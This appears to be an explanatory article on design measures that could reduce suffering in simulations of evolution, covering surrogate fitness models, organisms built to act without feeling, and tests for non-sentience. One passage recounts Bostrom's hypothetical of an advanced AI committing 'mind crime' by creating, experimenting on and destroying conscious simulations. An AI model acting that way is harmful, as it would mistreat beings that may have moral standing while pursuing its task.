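# Design measures that reduce suffering in simulations of evolution

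## What could suffer in a simulation of evolution, and what can its designer change?

A simulation of evolution is a computer program in which a population of artificial organisms reproduces with small inherited changes over many generations. Biologists use such programs to study how evolution works, and engineers use them to search for new designs. Some researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to understand life by building it, hope to evolve digital organisms that are as complex as animals and behave in ways that no programmer specified.

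Most simulated organisms have been very simple. A far more detailed simulation could contain organisms with something like nervous systems, and if it resembled nature, they would go hungry, flee from predators, fall ill and die, many of them young. If they could feel, running the program would cause suffering, and the total could be very large because computers can repeat a simulation many times. A designer has several ways to prevent this, such as predicting how well an organism would do without simulating its life, or limiting how bad a life can get. But all of them change the simulation, which may make it unsuitable for studying the question it was built for.

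### The evolutionary loop

*Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), a short history of evolution on computers, explains that any evolving system needs variation, differential reproduction and inheritance. A program arranges these in a loop. It starts with a population of organisms, each with a genome, a string of data that fixes how the organism is built and how it tends to behave. The organisms live for a number of time steps, and they sense, move, feed and perhaps learn during that time. Some leave more offspring than others. The offspring inherit their parents' genomes with random mutations, and the loop repeats with them. Over time, variants that help their carriers reproduce become more common.

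Death, hunger and pain make reproduction unequal in nature. A program can make it unequal in other ways, so simulated evolution does not require them.

How it does so depends on where fitness comes from. Fitness is the expected number of offspring an organism leaves, or the score a simulation uses in its place. In many programs the designer defines the score, such as the distance walked in a fixed time or the number of mazes solved. The program computes each organism's score and uses it to choose parents. Under one common rule, an organism's chance of becoming the parent of any given newborn equals its score divided by the population's total. If 1,000 organisms have scores that add up to 3,000, an organism scoring 6 has a 1 in 500 chance for each newborn. If the next generation also has 1,000 organisms, that organism can expect two offspring, while an average organism can expect one.

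Other programs have no score. An organism reproduces if it finds food and escapes predators for long enough, and its fitness is just the number of offspring an observer counts. Both approaches go back to the first years of computing. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed mutating a program and letting a human experimenter judge the results, which makes the experimenter the source of fitness. He tried this on one "child machine" and did not consider it much of a success. Nils Aall Barricelli, working at Princeton between 1953 and 1956, filled a row of cells with states that persisted or vanished depending on the states of other cells. Patterns that copied themselves arose, including parasites. In later work he made two patterns competing for the same space play a simple game, and only the winner reproduced.

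This difference matters a lot to the organisms if they can feel. When the designer sets the score, hunger and predators are optional, because an organism that scores badly can simply leave no offspring. When fitness emerges from survival, selection happens through starvation and predation, and the designer can't remove them without changing what evolves. Designers also face some pressure to build the harsher kind of world. Taylor and colleagues observe that many digital systems produce a burst of interesting activity and then nothing new, and they recommend modelling energy, matter and environment more carefully, with ecology as a guide. If they are right, the people who most want evolution to keep producing new things will tend to build worlds in which organisms can run out of energy.

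### Feeling, and whether a program could have it

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, from negative through neutral to positive. Suffering is experience with negative valence, at least when it is strong or lasts for some time, so a faint itch hardly counts.

The names programmers give to variables don't show whether a program can suffer. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Brian Tomasik (2014) describes a program that chooses the action "cry" whenever a variable called "mood" contains the word "sad". He would not call it conscious to any appreciable degree. He then describes a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. The robot broadcasts whichever reading departs furthest from its usual level of reward to its other computations, which adjust its behaviour and store the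 episode in a memory log. This roughly matches a leading theory that consciousness is information broadcast across a brain. Tomasik thinks this robot is marginally sentient but expects most people to disagree. People can therefore disagree about whether a program feels even when they know everything about how it works.

The whole subject therefore rests on the assumption that the right kind of computation could feel. This assumption has long had serious defenders, or at least people willing to plan for its being true. In the early 2000s, Thiel, Bergmann and Grey asked in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* whether people should refrain from creating beings capable of suffering in worlds where some suffering will predictably befall them. They recalled Job, *Paradise Lost* and *Frankenstein*, in which a creature reproaches its maker for needless misery, and the traditional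 defence that no richly complex world with free individuals can exclude the possibility of evils. They remarked that artificial life offers scope for testing some of these arguments empirically. A designer can run a small version of such a test by removing the predators from a simulated world and watching what still evolves.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a wider form of the problem, which he called mind crime. EA Forum's *Mind crime* defines it as the mistreatment of morally relevant computational processes. Bostrom imagined an advanced AI that creates conscious simulations, experiments on them, and destroys them once they yield no more information, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of a study. He thought mind crime was especially hard to avoid when someone uses evolutionary methods to produce human-like intelligence, at least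 if the process is meant to resemble biological evolution. He did not think every sentient simulation is wrong, since much depends on how good or bad the lives in it are.

In the same year, Tomasik (2014), in an essay on spreading wildlife through space, imagined virtual wildernesses whose animals have life-like digital brains and consciously suffer when they are eaten. He thought people might create them for reasons including nostalgia, entertainment and science, since large simulations might give insight into the dynamics of evolution. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that being made of an unfamiliar material need not prevent something from having moral standing, and that being engineered does not lower that standing. If anything, they expect makers to have extra duties to what they create, like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a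 pet. They end with possible policies.

David Pearce, a philosopher best known for proposing to abolish suffering through biotechnology, denies the assumption. In HedWeb's *Objections*, a series of replies to critics of that proposal, he argues that there is no evidence that feeling carries over from brains to other hardware. A simulated hurricane is not wet, and computers beat the world chess champion without any hint of consciousness. He hypothesises that only quantum-coherent states in living brains can explain how activity scattered across a brain amounts to one unified experience, a question known as the binding problem. If so, an ordinary computer has no subject in it, however well it reproduces an animal's behaviour. Pearce grants that none of this is decisive, and that the quantum hypothesis depends on a view of matter as itself experiential, which most scientists would be unwilling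 to accept. Other sceptics don't need the quantum hypothesis. The theoretical biologist Claus Emmeche, whom Thiel and colleagues discuss, holds that life requires a material basis and that a simulation is merely formal. Someone who thinks that only living things feel could conclude from this that simulated creatures do not. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that still others connect consciousness so closely with higher thought that they doubt whether even fairly clever animals have it. On that view, most of a simulated ecosystem would be insentient, even if simulated beings capable of higher thought were not.

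Nobody can settle this at present, so any claim that a simulation causes suffering is conditional on its organisms being able to feel. Any scientific value lost by preventing the suffering is lost whether or not they can. If Pearce is right, a designer who badly weakens an experiment to spare its organisms has prevented no suffering.

### Where the suffering would come from

Bostrom quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins on what happens in nature in any given minute: predators eat thousands of animals alive, others run for their lives, parasites devour some from within, and thousands more die of starvation, thirst and disease. The designer of a simulation can change each of these separately.

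One source is the conditions of life, such as hunger, cold, illness, injury and fear. These last, and in a world where organisms compete for scarce food they could take up most of a lifetime. Another is the manner of death. Starving takes many time steps and a predator may need only a few, but a program can also stop computing an organism between one step and the next, in which case there is no moment at which dying could feel like anything. (Whether a painless end still deprives the organism of something is a further question, on which moral philosophers disagree.)

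The third source is the set of signals by which organisms learn. It is easier to overlook because it would remain in a world with plenty of food and no predators. Evolution can change genomes between generations without any feeling, since a genome either gets copied or does not. But learning happens within a life, and an organism that learns needs some internal sign that things have gone well or badly. In reinforcement learning, a standard AI technique, a program receives a number called a reward after its actions and adjusts its tendencies to collect more. Tomasik cites evidence that the brain's dopamine system carries out a version of this known as temporal-difference learning. He argues that such operations are quite relevant to well-being, and gives even present-day learning programs a very small but nonzero degree of moral weight. His argument depends on both this resemblance and his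 premise that sentience comes in degrees, rather than everything morally important arriving at a single step in the making of a mind. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the neuroscience and still think that a low reward in a program has no moral importance.

If the signals do hurt, an organism that is well fed and dies painlessly may still have spent its life learning through pain which surfaces burn and which plants are poisonous. The sources of suffering also overlap. Hunger is both a condition of life and the signal that sends an animal to look for food. A designer who removes the feeling of hunger has to give organisms another reason to eat or feed them all, which changes what can evolve.

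### What the simulation is for

A measure that reduces suffering can prevent a simulation from answering some questions, or make its answers less accurate. The same measure may do no harm to one project and ruin another, so designers have to decide what a simulation is for before they choose measures.

Some people simulate evolution to obtain a useful design, such as a way for a robot to walk. According to Taylor and colleagues, most of the field worked on this kind of optimisation from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s. Only the final design matters for this purpose. An engineer can test the gait on an actual robot, and if it walks well, it makes no difference that the simulated ancestors never went hungry. Designers with this purpose lose nothing by taking a shortcut that finds an equally good design, so they have the least justification for letting organisms suffer.

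Design changes are much more likely to distort an estimate of how often an outcome occurs. Suppose a researcher wants to know in what fraction of worlds animals evolve good eyesight. Each run is a random sample, and the estimate is only as accurate as the match between the simulation's probabilities and the real ones. If good eyesight evolves in 20 out of 100 runs with predators and in 5 out of 100 without them (imaginary figures), the version without predators gives a correct estimate for worlds without predators, but the researcher wanted an estimate for worlds that have them. Each run may look normal on its own, so the researcher can detect the error only by comparing the frequencies from both versions.

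A researcher may also want to reconstruct a particular history, such as how one lineage of land mammals came to live in the sea or what our own ancestors went through. Droughts, famines and predators are part of that history, and leaving them out would make the reconstruction inaccurate. Coarser methods may still be enough for parts of the past that nobody is asking about. On HedWeb, Pearce objects morally to the most ambitious project of this kind, a full replay of human ancestors' lives. He argues that running an ancestor simulation sounds like reasonable research until one describes it as recreating slavery, torture and child abuse, and he finds it inconceivable that descendants who understood such suffering would create it again.

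Suffering is hardest to avoid in research on feeling itself. A researcher might want to know under what conditions pain evolves, or whether animals that can suffer do better than animals that can't but have equally good reflexes. The researcher can't answer these questions using only organisms that certainly feel nothing, though such organisms could serve as a comparison group. Some of this research is still possible if the designer limits how bad feelings can get without eliminating them.

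### An example with numbers

Suppose a simulation runs for 1,000 generations of 1,000 newborn organisms each, and a full lifespan is 1,000 time steps. Sentience onset, the point in development at which an organism might first be able to feel, comes at step 200. These numbers are made up for illustration.

The run then contains one million lives. If a life-step is one time step lived by one organism, the run has at most one billion life-steps, of which the 800 million after onset might be felt. Both totals are maximums, because organisms that die early live fewer steps. If half of them die at step 300, the run contains 650 million life-steps, of which 450 million might be felt. Possible experience falls by 44 per cent, but the organisms' conditions have not improved, and the half-million early deaths may well include the worst moments of the run.

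A count of life-steps therefore measures how much experience there could be, and to get from there to suffering one has to know the valence of each step. Write v for the valence of one organism at one step. The total suffering S is then

S = the sum, over all organisms and all steps after onset, of max(0, −v)

so that a step with a valence of −3 adds 3, and neutral or pleasant steps add nothing. No instrument can measure v, and the sum takes for granted that suffering adds up across individuals, which some moral theories reject. The sharp onset is a simplification too. If Tomasik is right that sentience comes in degrees, the 200 million steps before onset may deserve some small weight of their own.

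The expected number of felt life-steps is the total number of life-steps multiplied by the probability that the organisms feel anything. If that probability is 5 per cent, a full run has an expected 40 million felt life-steps, if expected values are the right guide to such cases. The total also depends on the simulation's purpose. Estimating with any confidence how often a one-in-a-thousand outcome occurs takes several thousand runs, which at this size contain several billion lives.

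### Replacement, reduction and refinement

Animal researchers have had to think about similar trade-offs for much longer. In *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three principles that laboratories and regulators still use. Replacement means using something that cannot feel instead of an animal. Reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals. Refinement means making the procedures less distressing for the animals that are still used.

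Replacement removes organisms from the sum by using something without valence in their place, reduction leaves fewer terms in the sum, and refinement raises v in the steps that remain. The measures available to a designer can be sorted as follows.

| Measure | Principle | Source of suffering affected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting fitness with a statistical model | Replacement | All three, in every life the model makes unnecessary |
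| Organisms that act but cannot feel | Replacement | All three |
| Selection without starvation or predators | Refinement | Conditions of life, manner of death |
| Judging organisms before sentience onset | Replacement or reduction | All three, in organisms that end before onset |
| Coarse simulation of lives that nobody studies | Replacement | All three, in those lives |
| A few detailed lives to correct a coarse model | Reduction | All three, through smaller numbers |
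| Degrees of well-being in place of pain | Refinement | Mainly the learning signals |
| A limit on how bad a life may get | Refinement | The worst part of each |

Early judgement works as a replacement if every organism ends before step 200, because no sentient creature ever exists. If the best tenth live on so that they can reproduce, it is a reduction, and at most 80 million of the 800 million felt life-steps remain.

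Replacement could reduce suffering the most, since an organism that cannot feel needs no further protection. But Thiel and colleagues noticed that the principle is hard to carry over from the laboratory, where biologists use models to spare animals, because a complex enough model might itself matter morally. The same difficulty arises within the simulation, where the designer has to make an organism's replacement accurate enough to show how that organism would have fared, without recreating the part that could feel.

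## Can a statistical model judge fitness in place of a lived life?

The simplest way to avoid simulating an organism's life is to predict how well it would have done. Selection needs a score for each genome, and a program that can estimate the score from the genome alone doesn't have to simulate the life. Engineers have used this method for decades, to save computing time rather than to reduce suffering. Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005) mentions aerodynamic simulations that take over ten hours each, and an evolutionary search may need many thousands of them. So engineers fit a statistical model, called a surrogate model, to the tests they have already done and use it to estimate the results of the rest.

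The idea dates back to at least 1963, when a group evolving logic circuits remarked that many generations with approximate scores seemed better than a few with exact ones (quoted in Preen and Bull's *On Design Mining*, 2015). By 2011, when Jin published the review *Surrogate-assisted evolutionary computation*, researchers had studied statistical models that estimate fitness for over a decade and had begun to use them on problems whose goals change over time.

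The usual surrogate is a formula or a small neural network. It has no body and goes through no sequence of events, so it is much less likely to suffer than the organism it replaces. However, a surrogate detailed enough to simulate the organism's whole life internally would again raise the question of whether it suffers.

### From a few lives to many predictions

The designer first runs some lives in full and stores each genome with its score. These genomes should cover the range of possible organisms fairly evenly. A program fits the model to the stored pairs, then produces new genomes by mutation, and the model predicts each one's score. A prediction takes almost no compute, so the program can produce as many genomes as the designer likes. It then runs only a few of them, choosing those that look promising or whose scores are hard to predict. It adds their real scores to the stored data,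 refits the model, and repeats the process.

*Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), a survey, uses the term "online training" for training a model on data that evolution produces as it runs. In offline training, the designer collects all the data beforehand. This has some moral appeal because no more lives have to be simulated once the training set is complete, but it also means that no later life can expose the model's mistakes.

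The program needs a measure of each prediction's uncertainty to pick out the candidates that are hard to predict. A Gaussian process, a common kind of surrogate, provides this measure. It is based on the assumption that similar genomes get similar scores. In a standard version, the expected correlation between the scores of two genomes a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2), which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

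Suppose the designer has run one life, which scored 2 on a scale where the average is 0 and the usual spread is 1. For a genome at distance 1 from that organism's genome, the model predicts a score of 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.8. At distance 3, it predicts 0.02 with an uncertainty of almost exactly 1, so the stored life barely helps to predict the score. Each new life improves the predictions for genomes close to it.

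The program can then rank candidates by

U = μ + κσ

where μ is the predicted mean, σ is the uncertainty, and κ is a number the designer chooses. Say one candidate has a predicted score of 6 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has 5 with an uncertainty of 2. With κ = 1 they get 6.5 and 7, so the program runs the less certain one. With κ = 0.5 they get 6.25 and 6, and the order reverses. A low κ keeps the search close to what has already worked. A high κ sends it towards unfamiliar organisms, and if these can feel, some of them may have bodies that work very badly.

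### How many real evaluations this saves

The most impressive reductions in the number of simulations come from engineering. *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018) evolved wing cross-sections, each described by ten numbers. It sought a low-drag design for every combination of the height of the wing's highest point and that point's position along the section. There were 625 combinations, of which 577 were geometrically possible. The program simulated 50 designs, fitted a Gaussian process to predict drag, and then simulated ten more designs per round until it reached 1,000. The same evolutionary search without the statistical model did worse even with 100,000 simulations. For the final designs, 90 per cent of the drag predictions were within 5 per cent of the simulated value.

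They also tested whether the ranking rule helped. Choosing designs by predicted score alone, or by uncertainty alone, gave a better model than spreading the evaluations evenly. Combining the two worked best, and its squared error on the best designs was roughly a tenth of that from spreading the evaluations evenly.

The surrogate in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* is closer to the case of organisms than the wing example is, because it had to predict behaviour. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) kept the agent fixed and evolved its surroundings, using a neural network to predict how the agent would fare in each new maze or video-game level. To reach the same quality and variety of mazes, the ordinary search needed 100,000 evaluations and the search with the surrogate about 34,000. For levels of a Mario game, the figures were about 5,800 and 2,500. The surrogate therefore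 saved 66 and 57 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the wings. The problems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the need to predict behaviour is probably part of the reason for the smaller savings. A stripped-down surrogate needed 10,000 evaluations on the Mario levels, more than the search with no surrogate.

One evaluation can also involve many lives. Chance affected how the maze agent did, so Bhatt and colleagues averaged 50 attempts for each maze, and their 34,000 evaluations took about 1.7 million attempts. Papers on surrogates may also report savings in something other than evaluations, such as time. *Green Optimization* (2026) cites a surrogate that cut the time needed to optimise a methanol cycle by 99 per cent, and notes that few studies look at energy use. A designer worried about suffering needs to know how many lives the program ran.

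### Selection finds the model's mistakes

Selection favours the highest predicted scores, and a prediction can be high because the genome is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true fitness of 3, and the prediction errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 6.2. If the program breeds from that candidate, the offspring will have similar genomes, which the model probably overrates too, and the next generation's winners will again include the largest overestimates. Jin thinks a search that uses only the model is very likely to end at a false optimum, which is a peak in the model's predictions but not in real fitness.

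More data can help, but only up to a point. Honda Research Institute Europe's *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent from the early 2000s, reports tests on mathematical functions with known optima. With two variables, a neural network trained on badly distributed samples had a false optimum, which 150 random samples removed. With twelve variables, adding 450 random samples to 1,000 existing ones did not remove the false optimum. A detailed organism would have far more than twelve variables in its genome. *Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Optimization of Large Problems* (Chugh, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists a large number of variables among the factors that make surrogates hard to build and manage.

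The usual remedy is to keep running some real organisms. The program can run part of every generation and predict the rest, or it can run all of some generations and none of others. In the Honda tests, each generation had twelve members. When the program randomly chose which organisms to run, it had to run nine to find the real optimum reliably. When it ran the ones with the best predictions and retrained the network on the results, about half were enough. For a program that runs whole generations, the patent generally recommends running more than half of the generations and adjusting that share as the model's measured error rises or falls.

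These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to run only one organism in ten, but they come from tiny populations and deliberately difficult functions. Half of a population of twelve is only six organisms, and a much smaller fraction might be enough in a population of 1,000.

How the program chooses which organisms to run also matters. *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) compared four methods on three test functions, allowing 1,200 real evaluations per run. Pre-selection was the most dependable. The program made 24 offspring, discarded the 12 with the worst predictions, ran the other 12, and took parents only from those. On one function, none of the four methods significantly beat an ordinary search when the network had a fixed structure. The researchers thought that the methods that grouped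 similar organisms had done worse because they relied on one network instead of several. Research on combining models continues, as in *An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models* (2026).

Pre-selection reduces the number of organisms that could suffer only if the researcher stops the search earlier, because the ordinary search in that experiment also ran twelve organisms per generation. A researcher who uses pre-selection and still runs all 1,000 generations may end up with better-adapted organisms, but will have run just as many lives.

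### New forms and changing rivals

A surrogate is least reliable about organisms unlike any that have lived. In the Gaussian process example, a genome at distance 3 got a score near the average because the model had no relevant data. The first animal with a crude eye might also score near the average. The uncertainty term gives the program a reason to run that animal, but there may be thousands of equally unfamiliar genomes, most of them useless. The uncertainty estimate can also be wrong, because it assumes that similar genomes do about equally well, and one mutation can turn a healthy animal into one that never develops a mouth. Bhatt and colleagues warn of a related problem in their mazes, where a small change to the layout can greatly change what the agent does.

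Competition causes a different kind of error. An antelope's speed might earn it a score of 6 while the predators are slow, and 2 after they become faster. Its genome is the same, so a model given only the genome cannot predict both scores. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) defines an AI agent's fitness as its expected result against opponents from the current population, so the score changes as their strategies change. *Towards co-evolution of fitness predictors and Deep Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes such a score from objective fitness and notes that the two may be only weakly correlated. For games with several goals, *Addressing Expensive Multi-objective Games with Postponed Preference Articulation via Memetic Co-evolution* (2017) finds it generally unclear what a surrogate should approximate, because each strategy usually has a set of best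 replies.

Preen and Bull tested whether to keep old scores in a surrogate's training data. They used an abstract model of six species, in which each species' fitness depended partly on its neighbours' genes, and they reset the surrogate before each round of training. Training only on recent organisms gave worse results than training on all the data after 480 real evaluations but better ones after 3,600, by which time the oldest scores came from partnerships that no longer existed. Training on all the data helped early on, but by the end the search had reached about the same level as one without a surrogate. Surrogates that also received the other species' genes did worse early on in most settings, perhaps because they had six times as many inputs and no more examples to learn from.

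They then evolved a row of six small wind turbines, which they 3D-printed and tested in front of a fan. The best group from the surrogate trained on recent data had 14.8 millijoules of rotational energy, compared with 12.2 for the best group from the surrogate trained on all the data. But all these species and turbines were cooperating. Predators and prey evolve against each other, so their old scores could go out of date even faster.

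Competition also makes it harder to skip lives. A predator needs something to hunt, so a program that runs one predator must run its prey too. If the program picks 100 candidates from a generation of 1,000 and each has to meet five rivals, it could run as many as 600 organisms, unless stand-ins replace the rivals.

### What remains of a million lives

The example run had 1,000 generations of 1,000 newborns, with at most 800 million life-steps that an organism might feel. If the program simulates one candidate in ten and predicts the fitness of the rest, the run has 100,000 lives instead of a million, and at most 80 million such life-steps.

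The program can retrain the model after every generation on the 100 lives it has just run, without running any extra ones. With the same total budget, Bhatt and colleagues got better results from about 220 small rounds of running and retraining than from six or seven large ones, mainly because the model could keep correcting its own errors. The saving in lives shrinks when retraining needs additional lives, as it may when rivals keep changing and the stored scores go out of date. This would happen, for example, if the program still ran one candidate in ten but occasionally ran a whole generation to get fresh data.

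| Whole generations run | Lives run | Felt life-steps, at most | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 80 million | 90% |
| Every 100th | 109,000 | 87 million | 89% |
| Every 10th | 190,000 | 152 million | 81% |
| Every 5th | 280,000 | 224 million | 72% |
| Every 2nd | 550,000 | 440 million | 45% |

If the Honda results carry over to larger populations, the designer will be near the bottom of this table.

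Repeated runs could wipe out the saving. If luck matters so much that each candidate needs 50 lives, as each maze needed 50 attempts, then 100,000 candidates need five million lives, five times as many as the original simulation. The total is lower than the original only with fewer than ten lives per candidate. Jin describes a way to account for luck with fewer lives, by averaging an organism's score with those of similar organisms that have already lived.

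Suffering may fall by a larger proportion than the number of lives, because candidates with high predicted scores will probably be healthier and better fed than most. Running uncertain candidates reduces this benefit, so a designer who wants to spare the organisms has a reason to choose a low κ, although a researcher who wants to discover new forms has a reason to raise it.

### What each kind of research loses

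Someone who wants a useful design loses very little by using a statistical model. The program can still run the finalists in the full simulation, which quickly exposes any false optimum. The search may miss a strange but excellent design that the model scored as average, but an engineer usually needs only one good design.

The damage is greater if a researcher wants to know how often something evolves, such as good eyesight. If the first animals with crude eyes get average predictions, they will leave an average number of offspring, although they might have left more in a full simulation, and good eyesight will evolve in too few worlds. If the program uses U to choose parents as well as to decide which animals to run, unfamiliar animals get extra offspring for being unfamiliar, and eyesight may evolve in too many worlds. Running more worlds won't fix either error, because every world has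 the same bias. The researcher would have to run some worlds in full to measure the bias. Very rare outcomes would be the hardest to correct, because even the full runs might contain no example of them.

Reconstructing a particular history requires a record of actual events, which a predicted fitness score doesn't provide. If nine in ten of a whale's ancestors existed only as predictions, the researcher would know roughly how many offspring each was expected to leave, but not what it ate or whether it ever went into the water. A surrogate model could still replace simulated lives in periods the researcher isn't studying, provided its errors don't produce the wrong animals at the start of the period being studied.

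Surrogates can predict more than a score. The 2023 survey of games mentions models that predict how often a player jumps or how long a level takes. But surrogates can only learn to predict what somebody recorded in the training lives, and even then some behaviour is hard to predict. The network that Bhatt and colleagues built predicts how often an agent visits each square but not the order of the visits, which makes jumps harder to predict. *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (2023) points out that the method used for the wings assumes quick and accurate access to the features that distinguish one design from another. A program can calculate a wing's height from its genome, but it may have to run an animal's life to find out whether the animal hunts at night. Gaier and colleagues accept that in such cases a model would have to predict the features too.

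Even an accurate prediction doesn't explain how the organism got its score. The Gaussian process in the wing experiments can show how strongly each part of a genome is associated with performance, which hints at where to look. But a gene may be associated with success because it sharpens hearing or because it makes the animal too timid to leave its burrow, and the model would give the same prediction in both cases.

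Surrogate models are of limited use in research on feeling. A model could estimate whether animals that can suffer leave more offspring than animals with equally good painless reflexes, but only after it had been trained on enough simulated lives of both kinds, so some animals would still have to suffer. If the animals that can suffer did better, the researcher would want to know what the pain had made them do, and would have to run some of their lives to find out.

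## Can organisms be simulated so that they act but feel nothing?

Many simulations need organisms that move and react, which a surrogate model can't replace because it only produces a score. The designer could try to build these organisms so that they feel nothing. A scripted deer, for example, might flee if a wolf is near, eat if food is near, and otherwise wander. If organisms without feeling could fill every role, a simulated world could keep its famines and predators without causing any suffering.

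The argument that this can work has three premises:

1. An organism can produce the behaviour the simulation needs without having any experience.
2. A designer can recognise the organisms that do so.
3. Evolution will not turn them into organisms that feel.

If someone gives each of the three premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent.

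### Behaviour without experience

The simplest design is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with an action. At each time step, the program finds the organism's current input in the list and carries out the paired action. An organism with 20 sensors that are each on or off has about a million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to store. But animals also respond to what happened earlier. If the right action depends on the last ten time steps, the list needs 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰, which is more than any computer could store.

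The designer also has to fill in the table. If they do this by running a detailed simulation of a deer and recording what it does, any suffering happens during the recording.

Small evolved networks are more practical, and they give some evidence that very different brains can behave equally well. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved simple organisms called animats in a game like Tetris. Blocks fell one at a time, and an animat moved left or right to catch some sizes and avoid others. It had two sensors, two motors and up to four elements between them, and its genome determined the connections. The researchers evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 60,000 generations on each task. On the easiest task, 13 of the 50 runs ended with animats that made no mistakes.

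In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compared two of these perfect players. One was a feedforward network, in which signals travelled only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, two inner elements also sent signals to each other, forming a loop. Six of the 13 perfect players had loops.

Under integrated information theory (IIT), this difference is decisive. IIT measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another with a number, Φ, which is roughly the information lost by cutting the system in two at its weakest point. A feedforward network has a Φ of zero because its later parts never affect its earlier ones, and according to IIT a system with a Φ of zero is not conscious, however well it performs. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) calls such designs "zombie networks". It adds that two theories Edelman helped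 develop also imply that a system without the right internal dynamics feels nothing.

Loops are never strictly necessary, because a programmer can "unfold" a network that has them by making one copy for each time step and sending signals from each copy to the next. An animat with four inner elements would need 144 to cover the 36 steps a block takes to fall, and a brain with a million elements would need a billion for a life of 1,000 steps. The unfolded brain would do exactly what the original did, so people who think feeling depends on what a system computes, and not on its wiring, will doubt that unfolding an animal's brain could end its pain.

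### Hoel's proposal

The designer therefore needs a way to recognise unfeeling organisms that doesn't depend on one theory being right. Hoel (2026) offers one in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a burn, and a qualiaphobic network is engineered to be a poor candidate for consciousness on as many theories as possible. Preventing suffering is one of Hoel's aims, but he mainly wants AI systems to have no moral claims that compete with ours. He writes about AI networks in general, especially those behind chatbots, and doesn't discuss simulated organisms. His reasoning should still apply to simulated organisms if their brains are neural networks.

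Hoel treats a theory of consciousness as a rule that takes facts about a system and predicts what it experiences. Some theories use facts about the system's internal workings, some use its behaviour, and some use both. A lookup table has almost no internal workings, so only theories based purely on behaviour could imply that it is conscious. (It does contain stored information, but if that were enough, books could be conscious too.)

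Hoel thinks purely behavioural theories fail for several reasons. Nobody can test them properly, because the prediction and the evidence come from the same behaviour. They can't explain why stimulating a brain makes a person see colours, and they account poorly for people who are dreaming or completely paralysed. They might also imply that showing a chatbot's output on two screens creates a second conscious subject. He concludes that a lookup table has minimal potential for consciousness and uses it as a reference point for judging other designs.

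This argument works by elimination, so it is only as good as the case against behavioural theories. *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, a blog post by jackmastermind about an earlier paper by Hoel, lists the claim that lookup tables are not conscious among the beliefs expressed in that paper. The 2026 paper at least argues for this claim.

Hoel suggests three ways to make a network qualiaphobic, one of which is to bring it closer to a lookup table. A feedforward network with a single inner layer is already close, but a network with loops has to be unfolded first. Engineers can already train a shallow network to copy a deeper one, and can replace some of a network's arithmetic with tables. However, Hoel warns that many small tables wired together are not equivalent to one big table.

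Another approach, fragmentation, uses the binding problem. Hoel wants networks whose parts could never combine into a unified experience. He thinks feedforward networks may qualify, but he presents a proof of this only as a goal for research. He also notes that, according to IIT, no neural network running as a program on a computer is integrated. If so, both animats feel nothing, and a designer who trusts IIT has no reason to forbid loops. Forbidding them is a precaution for people who think a program's own organisation could make it conscious.

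The remaining approach is to design networks that fail the conditions of today's most popular theories of consciousness. Hoel's example is global workspace theory, the broadcasting theory that Tomasik's robot roughly matched. He cites research by the AI company Anthropic on a part of its model Claude that the researchers consider a global workspace. Disabling much of that part left Claude's language largely intact but worsened its multi-step reasoning. Hoel expects this approach to be the easiest to carry out, but it offers the weakest protection if a future theory turns out to be correct. Networks can also repair themselves after part of them is disabled, so engineers would have to check that the workspace had not moved elsewhere in the network.

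Hoel accepts that his methods may need more computing power and may only approximate the original behaviour. Some consciousness might also survive in what he calls the remaining "attack surface", and engineers might be too confident that there was none. He thinks they would probably still have reduced the harm. If a qualiaphobic design lowered the probability of sentience in the example run from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected number of felt life-steps would fall from 40 million to 8 million (though Hoel leaves open whether "potential" can be converted into a probability). But if this reassured the designer into running ten times as many worlds, the expected number would rise to 80 million, double the original 40 million.

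### A test that must never approve a sentient organism

A designer could also test each organism before running it. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* describes what such a test would have to do. He worried that an AI might commit mind crime if its predictive models of people were so detailed that they were people themselves. The test would return 1 for every person and either 1 or 0 for everything else, so a 0 would guarantee that a program is not a person, while a 1 would leave open whether it is one. In theory, building the test requires only enough understanding of consciousness to be sure that certain programs don't have it.

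Suppose a designer has 1,000 possible organisms, and 200 of them could feel, but nobody knows which. A test that rejects all 200 is valid even if it also rejects 600 of the 800 harmless ones, and the designer can safely use the 200 it approves. A test that approves 790 harmless organisms and one that could feel is invalid, even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

This test is harder to build for sentience than for personhood. Being much simpler than a human may be enough to rule out personhood, but it doesn't rule out sentience in a mouse, or perhaps even in an insect. *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes video-game characters made of a few if-statements as "probably non-sentient". That sounds right, but Yudkowsky asked for certainty, so even the scripted deer might fail a strict version of his test.

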